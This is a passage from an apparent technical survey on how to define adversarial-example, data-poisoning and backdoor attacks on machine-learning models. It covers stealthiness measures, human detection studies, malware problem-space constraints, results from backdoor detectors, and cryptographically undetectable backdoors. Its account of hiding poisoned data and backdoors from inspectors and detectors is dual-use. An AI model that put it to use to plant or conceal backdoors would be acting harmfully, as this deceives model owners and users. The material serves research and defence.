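The attacker gets the wanted error on (0.3, 0.1, 0), and the other four original samples keep their correct labels. But the change also makes the model misclassify (0.2, 0.2, 0), which the attacker was not targeting, and it happens to correct the model's error on (−0.1, 0.4, 0). Whether the attack meets C_A depends on which of these inputs someone tests.

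| Test set | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The four samples the attacker didn't target | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All five original samples | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The four, plus (0.2, 0.2, 0) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The four, plus both further inputs | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The first two rows differ because of the targeted sample. This attack changes only the weights, so its adversarial sample is an unaltered input. If the test for C_A includes that input, a successful attack always lowers accuracy. Wu and colleagues say such attacks leave the predictions for *other* benign samples unchanged, and a written definition needs the same exception.

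In the last row, accuracy is the same before and after the attack even though two of the six answers have changed, so accuracy alone can mislead. This attack would pass an average test of C_A but fail one based on R3.

Wu and colleagues average C_A over a finite number of benign samples, so minimising that average gives the attacker a guarantee only for those samples. The owner cares about all the inputs the model will receive in use, so papers often state the condition for a distribution. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), for example, requires normal performance on inputs drawn from the distribution of clean data. In the running example, the harm from changing b then depends on how often inputs score between 0 and 0.5 under the benign model. The change does little harm if such inputs almost never occur, but if they make up a tenth of all inputs and the benign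 model labels them correctly, accuracy falls by ten points. A test can estimate the drop in accuracy only if its samples come from the same distribution and the attacker didn't use them to tune the attack.

### Average accuracy and rare groups

Average accuracy can hide a serious loss in a small group, even on a large test set drawn from the right distribution, because the average gives that group little weight. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, write the change in overall accuracy as the sum of w_c × R_c over all classes, where w_c is a class's share of the test samples and R_c is the change in its accuracy. With 100 classes of equal size, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points, the average doesn't change.

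These measurements come from models that had been repaired to remove a backdoor, so the repair caused the losses, not the attack. In one case on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points on average, while the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points, depending on the run. Checking only the attacker's target class would often have missed the largest loss, because in 36 of 48 combinations of data, attack and repair method, that class was never the one that lost most.

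An attack can also preserve overall accuracy while greatly reducing accuracy on a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) poisoned 0.5% of the data for a classifier that identifies vehicles from street recordings, to make it label trucks as cars. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings. The poisoned model's overall accuracy was 87.44%, compared with 87.6% for a clean model, but it labeled 94.87% of trucks as cars with or without the trigger. The model therefore meets C_A on average but fails it badly for trucks. Since the trigger made no difference, the attack is hardly a backdoor, and Dahme says it reduces to one that only changes labels.

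Dahme adds that ruining one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, which is true if the other classes are unaffected and the test data contain the same proportions. His figures deserve some caution because they come from a preprint about a single small network, with fewer than 80 trucks left for testing after training. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that labelled everything "car" would score almost as well as the clean one. If the clean model had recognised nearly all trucks, failing to recognise 95% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, not 0.16. Either accuracy on other classes improved, or the clean model was already mislabelling many trucks as something other than cars.

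An attack can leave accuracy on small groups almost unchanged. *FIDA* (Chen et al., 2026) puts a backdoor into an encoder, a network that turns face photographs into numbers from which a classifier predicts a label. With race as the label, overall accuracy was 76.29% for the clean encoder and 76.92% for the backdoored one. Across the five race labels, the change ranged from a loss of 0.87 points to a gain of 2.21. Accuracy on the smallest group, a mixed category called "Others" with 351 test images, fell from 27.92% to 27.07%.

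This result also shows why a condition for each group needs a baseline. The backdoored model is wrong about nearly three quarters of the "Others" group, so it fails any strict requirement that its answers there be correct. But the clean model was almost as bad, so C_B had already failed for most of these images. Comparing each group's accuracy before and after the attack avoids blaming the attacker for errors the clean model already made.

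Sometimes the attacker wants equal treatment of groups on clean data. The backdoor in *Anchoring Bias* (2026) is meant to make a model treat demographic groups unequally only when a trigger is present. On clean inputs, the attacker wants the accuracy gap between the targeted group and everyone else to be close to zero, so that the model passes an ordinary fairness test. A small gap isn't enough for benign consistency, because the model could be equally bad for both groups. The attacker's formula therefore has a separate term for correct answers on clean inputs.

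When a defended model loses accuracy, testers should also check whether the defence caused the loss. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues studied a defence that removes unusual training examples as suspected poison (*Like Oil and Water*, 2025). It also removed legitimate examples from small groups, and accuracy on the worst-affected group fell from 55% to 41%.

### How much loss to tolerate

Few attacks leave accuracy unchanged, so a definition needs to limit how far it can drop. Published descriptions of a small drop vary widely.

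| Source | Loss of clean accuracy | How the source describes it |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* | less than 0.5%, from 91.7% | minimal impact |
| *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* | up to 3.3 points | often near baseline |
| Chen and colleagues | up to 6 points, depending on the task | negligible |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1.5 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 | accuracy maintained |

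*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes a stricter view. It finds that nearly all the backdoor methods it compares lower clean accuracy, and argues that those that lower it most violate the attack's own objective. The same loss of accuracy can also matter more in one application than in another. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports losses of up to five percentage points for backdoored models that classify medical images. Losing five points doubles the errors of a model that was 95% accurate.

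Choudhary and colleagues include the limit in their definition. A clean classifier's error rate must be below ε (here a bound on errors, not a perturbation budget), and the backdoored model's error rate may be at most ε + c, where c is small enough to "remain unnoticeable for the downstream task". This ties the limit to what an owner would notice, which is the reason for having C_A. But c limits the loss of accuracy only if the clean model's error rate is close to ε. If ε is 10% and c is 2%, a model with a 4% error rate before the attack could have a 12% error rate afterwards, a loss of eight percentage points. Measuring the loss from the clean model's actual accuracy avoids this.

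Whether an owner would notice a drop in accuracy also depends on what the owner knows about the model. A company that trained its own model has the old accuracy on record and may notice a drop of one percentage point, if it exceeds the usual variation between tests. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can compare its accuracy only with the advertised figure, and an attacker who publishes the model can advertise the lower accuracy.

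## How to state that a changed input is inconspicuous

Wu and colleagues express the stealthiness of an altered input as its distance from the original, D_x(x0, xε). They leave the choice of distance measure to whoever applies the definition. That choice can determine whether an altered input counts as an attack, because one change may be smaller than another under one measure but larger under a different one.

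Three distances are commonly used to compare the original numbers with the altered ones. L0 counts how many numbers changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest change to any one number.

In the running example, the sample (0.3, 0.1, 0) has a score of 0.4. An attacker can flip the model's label by lowering x2 a lot, or by lowering x1 and x2 a little each. The correct label stays +1 in both cases.

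| Change | New score | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 lowered by 0.41 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| x1 and x2 lowered by 0.21 each | −0.02 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Only the first attack qualifies if the definition allows just one number to change, and only the second qualifies if it allows each number to change by up to 0.25.

### A small patch and a faint overall change

The same disagreement arises with images. Suppose two attackers alter a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, where each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255. One changes every colour value by 200 within a square of 4 by 4 pixels. The other changes every colour value in the photograph by 8, the standard budget for photographs of this size.

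| Distance | Patch | Faint overall change | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 16 | 1,024 | Patch |
| L2 | 1,386 | 443 | Faint overall change |
| L∞ | 200 | 8 | Faint overall change |

The L2 ranking depends on how much the patch changes each value. If it changed each value by less than 64 steps, the patch would have the smaller L2 distance as well as the smaller L0 distance.

None of these distances accounts for how people see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel. People will hardly notice the shift, but for most photographs it is a large change under all three distances.

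Perceptual measures are intended as an improvement, but two of them can rank the same changes in opposite orders. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 if they are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a trained neural network responds to the two images, and is 0 if they are identical. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports both for a black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels and for a faint change to the whole image with a budget of 8 steps. SSIM was 0.953 for the patch and 0.928 for the faint change, which makes the patch closer to the original. LPIPS was 0.034 for the patch and 0.011 for the faint change, which makes the faint change closer. A definition that requires only "perceptual similarity" is therefore still incomplete.

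### Budgets, penalties and valid inputs

An author can set a hard limit on the chosen distance, D_x ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Alternatively, the author can use the distance as a penalty, so that the attacker minimises D_x + λI.

Suppose an attacker has three candidate changes, for which the model gives the attacker's label probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. The cross-entropy losses are about 2.3, 0.7 and 0.1.

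| Change | Distance | Loss | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 10 | Sum, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 27 | 50 |
| B | 8 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 15 | 22 |
| C | 16 | 0.1 | 16.1 | 17 | 18 |

With a budget of 8, the attacker chooses B, because C exceeds the budget and A has a higher loss than B. With a penalty, the attacker chooses A when λ is 1, B when it is 10 and C when it is 20. Someone who reads only that an attack "penalises distance" therefore can't tell how large its changes are.

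A budget has a different drawback, because it treats all changes within it as equally stealthy. Wu and colleagues describe a well-known method that changes every number by exactly the budget, even if a smaller change would be enough. Liu and colleagues compared this method with one that searches for the smallest L2 change. The mean squared difference per colour value was 59.2 for the first method and 3.7 for the second. A report should therefore give both the budget and the distances the attack produced.

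The altered input must also be a possible input. Wu and colleagues write this as xε ∈ Z_x, where Z_x is the set of allowed inputs. For an image file, Z_x might contain only images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. This rules out a pixel value of 260, and also changing a pixel value by 0.3, which would disappear when the attacker saved the file.

Z_x matters more when the attacker has to print the altered image or attach it to an object. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera angle and lighting distort the image further, so faint changes may not survive. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers who study physical attacks therefore often replace the limit on distance with a requirement that the object look natural. Some also restrict the attacker to printable colours. The colour restriction belongs in Z_x because it concerns what the attacker can make, while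 the requirement to look natural concerns stealthiness.

### Five sets of rules for the attacker

"Looks natural" and "looks the same as the original" are different requirements. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces", or sets of inputs that an attacker may use. The attacker has to fool the model in all five, but the spaces differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and whether the attacker must also deceive a person.

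| Action space | Given starting input? | People the attacker must deceive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | Anyone comparing the altered input with the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | Nobody | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | No | Anyone who sees or hears the input | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras and guards |
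| Content-constrained input | No | Nobody | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nobody | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An indistinguishable change must be undetectable to a human. A content-preserving change can be as obvious as the attacker likes, provided that the content survives. For example, people who watch an illegal stream are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture. A content-constrained input must have a certain kind of content but need not preserve the content of a particular original, so a spammer can write an advertisement from scratch.

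A distance D_x(x0, xε) requires an original input x0. It suits the indistinguishable perturbation, but in the last three action spaces there may be no original. For non-suspicious inputs, stealthiness must be a property of xε alone, such as the share of viewers who think something is wrong with it. For the remaining action spaces, an author who wants to use Definition 1 must replace stealthiness with a condition on content or drop it.

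The action space depends on the surroundings as well as on the type of input. In one example, an attacker hides a command to a voice assistant in an innocuous recording. The recording must sound harmless only if somebody is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who isn't worried about a spoken confirmation has little reason to worry about a suspicious recording. Similarly, the person in disguise doesn't need to look normal if no guards are present.

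### Does an attack have to be imperceptible?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. They were criticising well over fifty papers on defences, nearly all of which gave the attacker a random starting image and limited the change by a distance such as L∞. Many of the papers justified this on security grounds.

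The core of the objection is that an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from a different input. Being less noticeable often helps, but attackers don't give up because they can't be perfectly invisible. Gilmer and colleagues test this against the examples that other researchers had used:

- An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a subtly altered sign may not even work on the car's model.
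- Malware authors need a program that works, and have no reason to keep it close to a randomly chosen earlier version.
- An impostor at a guarded checkpoint would rather have a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera than a pair of glasses that fools only the camera.
- Altering a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount achieves little if a bank teller later looks at the picture. Ordinary forgery may work better.

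Even if imperceptibility is the right goal, L0, L2 and L∞ approximate it poorly, as the shifted photograph shows. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and how motivated they are to find differences.

Gilmer and colleagues add that an attacker may not need to change anything. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Under a definition that requires the model to label the original correctly, such an error isn't an attack, but it may harm the model's owner just as much. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, instead argued that for security the total number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models.

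The paper itself gives grounds for the two main replies to the objection. One is that a small budget makes robustness measurable. If a change is small enough to preserve the correct label, researchers can reuse the original's label and test a model on millions of altered inputs without anyone labeling them. Gilmer and colleagues say that the researchers who introduced this test meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems.

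This reply justifies small budgets in a benchmark, but it doesn't show that real attackers respect them. By 2018, the hope that solutions would carry over had also not come true. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for MNIST digits, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they let the attacker change the background freely while leaving the digit readable. Even robustness within the budget was harder to measure than expected. Later work showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their developers had reported, because the original tests had missed effective changes within the budget.

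The other reply is that attackers can use less noticeable attacks for longer before somebody detects them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this may be true, and that such attacks may be easier to deny. These advantages make stealth valuable, but they don't show that an attack without it fails. They therefore support a penalty on noticeable changes better than a hard limit.

The objection therefore counts against making imperceptibility part of the definition of "attack", but it allows that some attacks are imperceptible. Definition 1 is compatible with this if "hard to notice" means hard for a particular observer to notice, but an author who writes only "L∞ ≤ 8" has not said who that observer is. The paper, published in 2018, left open the possibility that a realistic case might still emerge.

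### What people notice

Many papers claim that their changes are invisible without testing this on human observers. Liu and colleagues tested the claim on 20 published attacks, half adversarial examples and half backdoor attacks. They applied all 20 to six image datasets, including small photographs, traffic signs, digits and larger photographs from ImageNet.

Senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs of images. One group saw each altered image next to its original and judged whether the two looked identical. Another group saw three unaltered images from the same dataset for reference, then judged whether each further image was benign or suspicious. A third group made the same judgement without reference images.

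| | Original shown alongside | Three reference images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 504 | 512 | 510 |
| Altered images flagged | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Unaltered images flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

Of the last two groups, the one without reference images detected 5.7 percentage points more of the altered images, but its false alarm rate was also 11.2 points higher, nearly double. The people in it were probably just more willing to call any image suspicious, so their higher detection rate is weak support for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that people without reference images are not easier to fool. A detection rate is little evidence of how stealthy an attack is unless the false alarm rate is reported with it.

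How often participants noticed a change depended heavily on its type. With the original alongside, they noticed 92.7% of patches on average, and 62.0% of the faint overall changes used in adversarial examples. With only reference images, they flagged 49.4% of these faint changes. Most of the attacks with faint changes had a budget of 8 steps, which Liu and colleagues consider too large to go unnoticed. Participants noticed only 23.3% of the changes made by the method that searches for the smallest L2 change, even with the original alongside.

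Whether people notice a change to the look of a whole image can depend on whether they see the original. Participants noticed an Instagram-style colour filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons, but flagged it in only 33% to 39% of cases when they couldn't see the original. People are used to filtered photographs. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the filter is not an indistinguishable perturbation, but it is often a non-suspicious input. By contrast, participants in all three groups flagged one of the patches about 99% of the time.

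Faint changes were also harder to see in busy photographs than on plain backgrounds. In one dataset, which puts digits over patches of photographs, the unaltered images looked so odd that people without references flagged 48.8% of them as altered. For ImageNet, the false alarm rate stayed below 5.5% in every group.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether any of 24 image measures could replace human judges. They ranked the attacks by each measure and by how often people detected them, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. SSIM is higher for more similar images, so its ideal value is −1. The table includes the spectral angle mapper, a measure from remote sensing that was among the best predictors.

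| Measure | Original shown alongside | Three reference images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Spectral angle mapper | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Several measures predicted fairly well which changes people would notice when they saw the altered image beside the original. None did as well when the original was absent, which makes sense because every measure in the table compares the altered image with the original. L0 was a misleading guide to visibility, since patches change the fewest pixels but were the easiest to spot.

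A measure can also work for one type of change and fail for another. Among attacks that make faint overall changes, LPIPS correlated at 0.81 with the judgements of people who saw reference images, while L∞ correlated at only 0.05. This is probably because most of these attacks used the same L∞ budget, so their L∞ values barely differed, although people could tell the attacks apart.

These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The participants knew they were looking for altered images, and the small images were enlarged to four times their original size. However, they worked quickly, taking a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs. The study is a good model of an auditor checking a dataset, but not of a driver passing a road sign. An author who claims a change is inconspicuous should therefore say who looked at it, what they could compare it with, how long they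 had, and how often they flagged unaltered inputs.

### Inputs that are not images

Distances are even less informative for computer programs. A malware detector converts a program into a list of numbers, called features. One feature might be 1 if the program requests permission to send text messages and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker can easily work out which features would have to change for the detector to classify the program as harmless. But the attacker needs a working program, and there may be none with exactly those features.

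Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of feature lists the "feature space" and the set of real objects the "problem space". Adding one component to a program may require adding others to make it run, and these change features the attacker didn't intend to change. If the original features are x and the intended change is δ, the altered program has the features x + δ + η, where η is the unintended change. A small δ therefore doesn't guarantee a small change to the program, or even to its features.

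Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack in the feature space is necessary but not sufficient for one in the problem space. If no permitted change to a program's list of features fools the detector, no permitted change to the program will. But a changed list may fool the detector even though no corresponding program exists, so a result obtained only on lists of features is not yet an attack on a malware detector.

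They define a valid change by four constraints instead of a limit on distance. In the table, z is the original object and T(z) is the altered one.

| Constraint | Formal requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T belongs to a set of changes the attacker can make | The attacker may add code but not remove it |
| Preserved semantics | z and T(z) give the same result in every test of a chosen set | A program produces the same output for the same test input |
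| Plausibility | T(z) passes a set of tests, usually carried out by people | Source code looks as if a person wrote it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected processing step A | Removing unused code leaves the program unchanged |

The attacker then looks for a change that satisfies all four and makes the model give the desired label. Plausibility is the closest of the four to stealthiness. The available transformations play the same role as Z_x, and preserved semantics ensures that the altered program is still malware, so "harmless" is still the wrong label. Robustness to preprocessing has no direct counterpart in Definition 1.

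The constraints are meant to apply to other inputs too, but the last one, taken literally, is too strict for some of them. Pierazzi and colleagues give image compression as an example of a processing step. Compression usually changes at least a few pixels, even in an unaltered photograph, so hardly any image would satisfy A(T(z)) = T(z). A more sensible requirement for images would be that the model still gives the attacker's label after compression.

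In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) dispute whether all four constraints are necessary. They accept the first two but, citing Gilmer and colleagues, argue that plausibility shouldn't be a strict requirement, because a program may only have to get past an automatic detector, and deceiving a human analyst is a separate goal. They also object that earlier work assumed that certain kinds of changes look plausible but did not test this on people. On preprocessing, they say that no machine-learning malware detector yet includes the supposedly trivial steps that would remove the attacker's changes, and that such steps are difficult to carry out reliably.

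Both positions make sense, but for different systems. If analysts inspect the programs that a detector lets through, they will reject one that looks strange, so the definition needs a plausibility test with real analysts. If nobody inspects these programs, requiring plausibility adds a condition that the attacker can ignore. Likewise, the list of preprocessing steps should match what the system under attack does. A stricter list can still show whether an attack would survive a simple improvement to the system.

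Preserved semantics is less controversial, but it is only as strict as the tests used to check it. Because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence relative to a chosen set of tests. Scano and colleagues found that earlier evaluations often checked little more than whether an altered program could be installed and started. A program can pass such a check even if it no longer does what its author intended, and counting it as a success inflates the attack's reported success rate. Scano and colleagues argue for comparing what the original and altered programs do when they run.

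## How to state that poisoned data or an altered model is inconspicuous

An altered input must go unnoticed by the people who see it. Poisoned data must also go unnoticed by whoever inspects the training set, and an altered model by whoever tests it. Wu and colleagues express the stealthiness of backdoor attacks as D_x(x0, xε), the same distance they use for adversarial examples. For weight attacks, they add D_w(w0, wε), a distance between the benign and adversarial weights. Both distances leave out much of what an inspector might notice.

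### Triggers and labels

A training set contains labels as well as inputs, and either can look wrong. Wu and colleagues call a trigger visible if people can see the change but would still label the image correctly, as with a yellow sticker on a stop sign. An invisible trigger may be a faint pattern, or a distortion of shape or colour too slight to notice.

The attacker may also change the label of an image with the trigger, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit". In label-consistent poisoning, the label matches what people see in the image.

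| | Label looks wrong | Label matches the image |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | A stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit" | A speed limit sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit" |
| Invisible trigger | A stop sign with a faint pattern, labeled "speed limit" | A speed limit sign with a faint pattern, labeled "speed limit" |

An inspector can catch attacks that use wrong labels by checking the labels alone, and attacks that use visible triggers by looking only for strange marks. An example with an invisible trigger and a wrong label looks like an ordinary labelling mistake, which most large datasets contain. An invisible trigger with a correct label gives a human inspector the least to notice.

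D_x doesn't distinguish the two columns because it compares only images. If an attacker relabels an image of a stop sign as "speed limit" without altering it, D_x is zero, but anyone who reads the label can see the error. A stealthiness condition for training data should therefore cover the image and its label together. It could, for example, limit the share of inspectors who reject the pair.

Label-consistent poisoning also complicates adversarial inconsistency. Wu and colleagues describe poisoned images that look like the target class to people, but whose features, as extracted by a model, resemble those of another class with the trigger. These images are correctly labeled, so a model that learns their labels makes no error until somebody shows it, after training, a stop sign with the trigger. Wu and colleagues write xε for both the poisoned training image and the triggered input, but a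 definition of this attack needs separate symbols. A data inspector sees the training image, while a user or bystander sees the triggered input.

### A repeated pattern

A visible trigger may seem harmless in one image, but Wu and colleagues note that people may become suspicious if it appears often in images with the same label. For example, a sticker on one road sign could be vandalism, but hundreds of identical stickers, all on signs labeled "speed limit", are hard to explain that way.

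Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 of them labeled "speed limit", and an inspector looks at 100 images chosen at random. If only one image has a sticker, the inspector has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. If 500 images have the same sticker and the label "speed limit", the inspector has a 63% chance of seeing at least one and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If the inspector instead chooses all 100 images from those labeled "speed limit", about ten will have stickers. Even if each stickered image looks the same, the attack's stealthiness depends on how many there are and how the inspector samples the training set.

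The stealthiness of poisoned data is a property of the whole dataset, which averaging D_x over the training set doesn't capture. Five hundred identical stickers can have the same average distance as 500 different stickers of the same size and contrast, but the identical ones form a pattern. An author could state stealthiness as the probability that an inspector following a given procedure rejects the poisoned dataset, compared with the probability that the same inspector rejects an unaltered one.

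Some attackers vary the trigger from image to image. This removes the most obvious repetition, but the poisoned images must still have something in common, or the model couldn't learn to respond to it. A program may find this regularity even if people can't. Choudhary and colleagues cite recent work in which poisoned samples left separable signatures in the features that a model learned. Anyone who claims that "inspectors notice nothing" should therefore state whether the inspectors may use software.

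### Distances between weights

D_w can be L0, L2 or L∞, applied to the parameters instead of the input. The table compares three changes to the running example, whose weights are (1, 1, 0) with b = 0.

| Change | Parameters changed | L2 | Labels changed among the five test samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of x3 from 0 to −3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| b from 0 to −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All weights multiplied by 10 | 2 | 12.7 | 0 |

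The smallest change is the only one that an accuracy test on these samples would reveal.

If the attacker flips bits in a device's memory, an author might count the flipped bits, but a change that takes more flips can alter a weight less. Suppose a device stores each weight as an eight-bit whole number from −128 to 127. Flipping only the highest bit changes the weight by 128, while going from 3 to 4 takes three flips, because the stored digits change from 00000011 to 00000100. The number of flips measures how much the attacker has to do in memory, but not how strange the new weight looks.

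An author can also restrict the altered weights with a constraint, Z_w, which is a hard limit like a perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues give sparsity and bounds as examples. A sparsity constraint might let the attacker change at most ten parameters, and a bound might keep every weight between −1 and 1.

Like the comparison R3, D_w requires a benign model, which may never have existed if the attacker poisoned the training data. Wu and colleagues' formula for backdoor attacks therefore doesn't contain w0. Training a benign model afterwards helps little, because its weights may be far from those of the poisoned model merely by chance.

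### Why a small distance may not hide a change

An owner who kept a copy of the original weights can find even a single flipped bit by comparing the two files, so no change is small enough to be stealthy to this owner. An owner without a copy can't calculate D_w and has to look for something unusual in the altered model itself.

Whether changes to a model look unusual depends on their pattern as well as their size. Suppose an attacker changes 100 weights by 0.01 each. The L0 distance is 100, the L2 distance is 0.1 and the L∞ distance is 0.01, whether each weight goes up or down. If the directions are random, the changes largely cancel out, and the sum of the 100 weights typically moves by about 0.1. If all the weights increase, the sum moves by 1. A test that adds up these weights could therefore detect the uniform increase but miss the random changes.

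A larger distance can even make an attack harder to detect. Choudhary and colleagues study models in which a hidden change to some of the weights carries the backdoor. The attacker also adds random noise to those weights, which masks the pattern that a detector would look for. If each group of d weights receives noise with variance τ², and the hidden change has an average squared length of σ², the noise raises the average squared distance to the original weights w0 from σ² to σ² + dτ². Requiring a small D_w would rule out the noise that is meant to hide the attack.

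### Naming the detectors

An author can also require that specific backdoor detectors miss the attack, instead of limiting the distance. In a May 2026 paper, Choudhary and colleagues tested whether three such detectors could find traces of their backdoor. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest input change that pushes inputs towards that label, and it flags the model if one label needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE looks for signs of a trigger in the model's internal features, and UNICORN combines both approaches.

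The tests covered three types of image classifier and three datasets. For each of the nine combinations, Choudhary and colleagues made ten backdoored models and ten reference models, which contained the noise but not the hidden change. They measured each detector's advantage, the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of reference models it flags. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1. The first two columns below show the published rates averaged over all nine combinations.

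| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Reference models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33% | 34% | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 31% | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 31% | 17% | 0.21 |

The mean advantage over all three detectors was 0.12, which the paper calls close to random guessing. Neural Cleanse's advantage of 0.14 overstates its performance, because it flagged slightly more reference models than backdoored ones overall and the measure ignores the sign. With ten models of each kind, chance alone produces differences of this size. FeatureRE flagged nearly every model of one type and none of the other two types, regardless of whether the models had a backdoor.

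UNICORN did better, flagging 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 reference models. Its advantage reached 0.50 in two combinations. In one, it flagged nine of ten backdoored models and four of ten reference models. In the other, it flagged five backdoored models and no reference models. Ten models are too few to draw conclusions about any single combination, but the totals suggest that UNICORN detects some trace of the backdoor, which is easy to miss in the overall mean of 0.12.

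A detector-based definition needs a false alarm rate, just as tests with human observers do. Even with one, passing the test shows only that particular detectors with particular settings missed the attack. Choudhary and colleagues describe the field's history as a cycle in which new detectors exploit the traces of current attacks, and new attacks then suppress them.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

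A cryptographic definition avoids this cycle by covering every efficient detector, including those not yet invented. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability by comparing two training procedures, Train and Backdoor. Train is the ordinary procedure that the client asked for. Backdoor returns a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change an input slightly so that it receives the opposite label.

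Their definition compares the models that the two procedures produce. Choudhary and colleagues state the same idea as a game, which works as follows with Goldwasser and colleagues' procedures:

1. A referee secretly flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee produces a model with Train, and on tails with Backdoor.
2. The referee gives the model to a tester, who may know how the attack works but doesn't have the key.
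3. The tester says whether the model has a backdoor.

A tester who guesses at random is right half the time. The tester's advantage is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of a correct answer, and it equals the advantage used for the three detectors. For example, UNICORN's rates of 90% and 40% mean that it would be right about 90% of the backdoored models and 60% of the reference models, and so in 75% of games. Its advantage is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

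The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" depend on a security parameter n, a number that grows with the size of the problem. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below each of the fractions 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. The two kinds of model can therefore differ under this definition, and a tester with unlimited time might tell them apart easily.

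This definition also implies much of benign consistency. An efficient tester can measure accuracy on labeled samples, so if Train reliably produces accurate models, an undetectable Backdoor must also reliably produce them.

The attacker's success condition, in contrast, is a prediction change, because the model must reverse its earlier answer. To claim that the attack causes errors, an author must therefore also assume initial correctness and truth proximity.

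### What the tester may see

Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability, which differ in what the tester can see.

| Version | What the tester can use |
|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Certain averages over the data, such as the model's average loss |
| Black-box | The model's answers to inputs that the tester chooses |
| White-box | The complete model, including all its weights |

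White-box undetectability is the strongest form, since a tester who has the weights can also run the model on any input. "White-box" usually describes what an attacker knows, but here it describes what the tester knows, so an author should say whose access is meant.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure if secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions exist, which most of modern cryptography assumes. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient tester can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, even if the tester can read the backdoored model's weights. But somebody who reads the weights may still recognise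 that the model has a backdoor, so the backdoor isn't guaranteed to be white-box undetectable.

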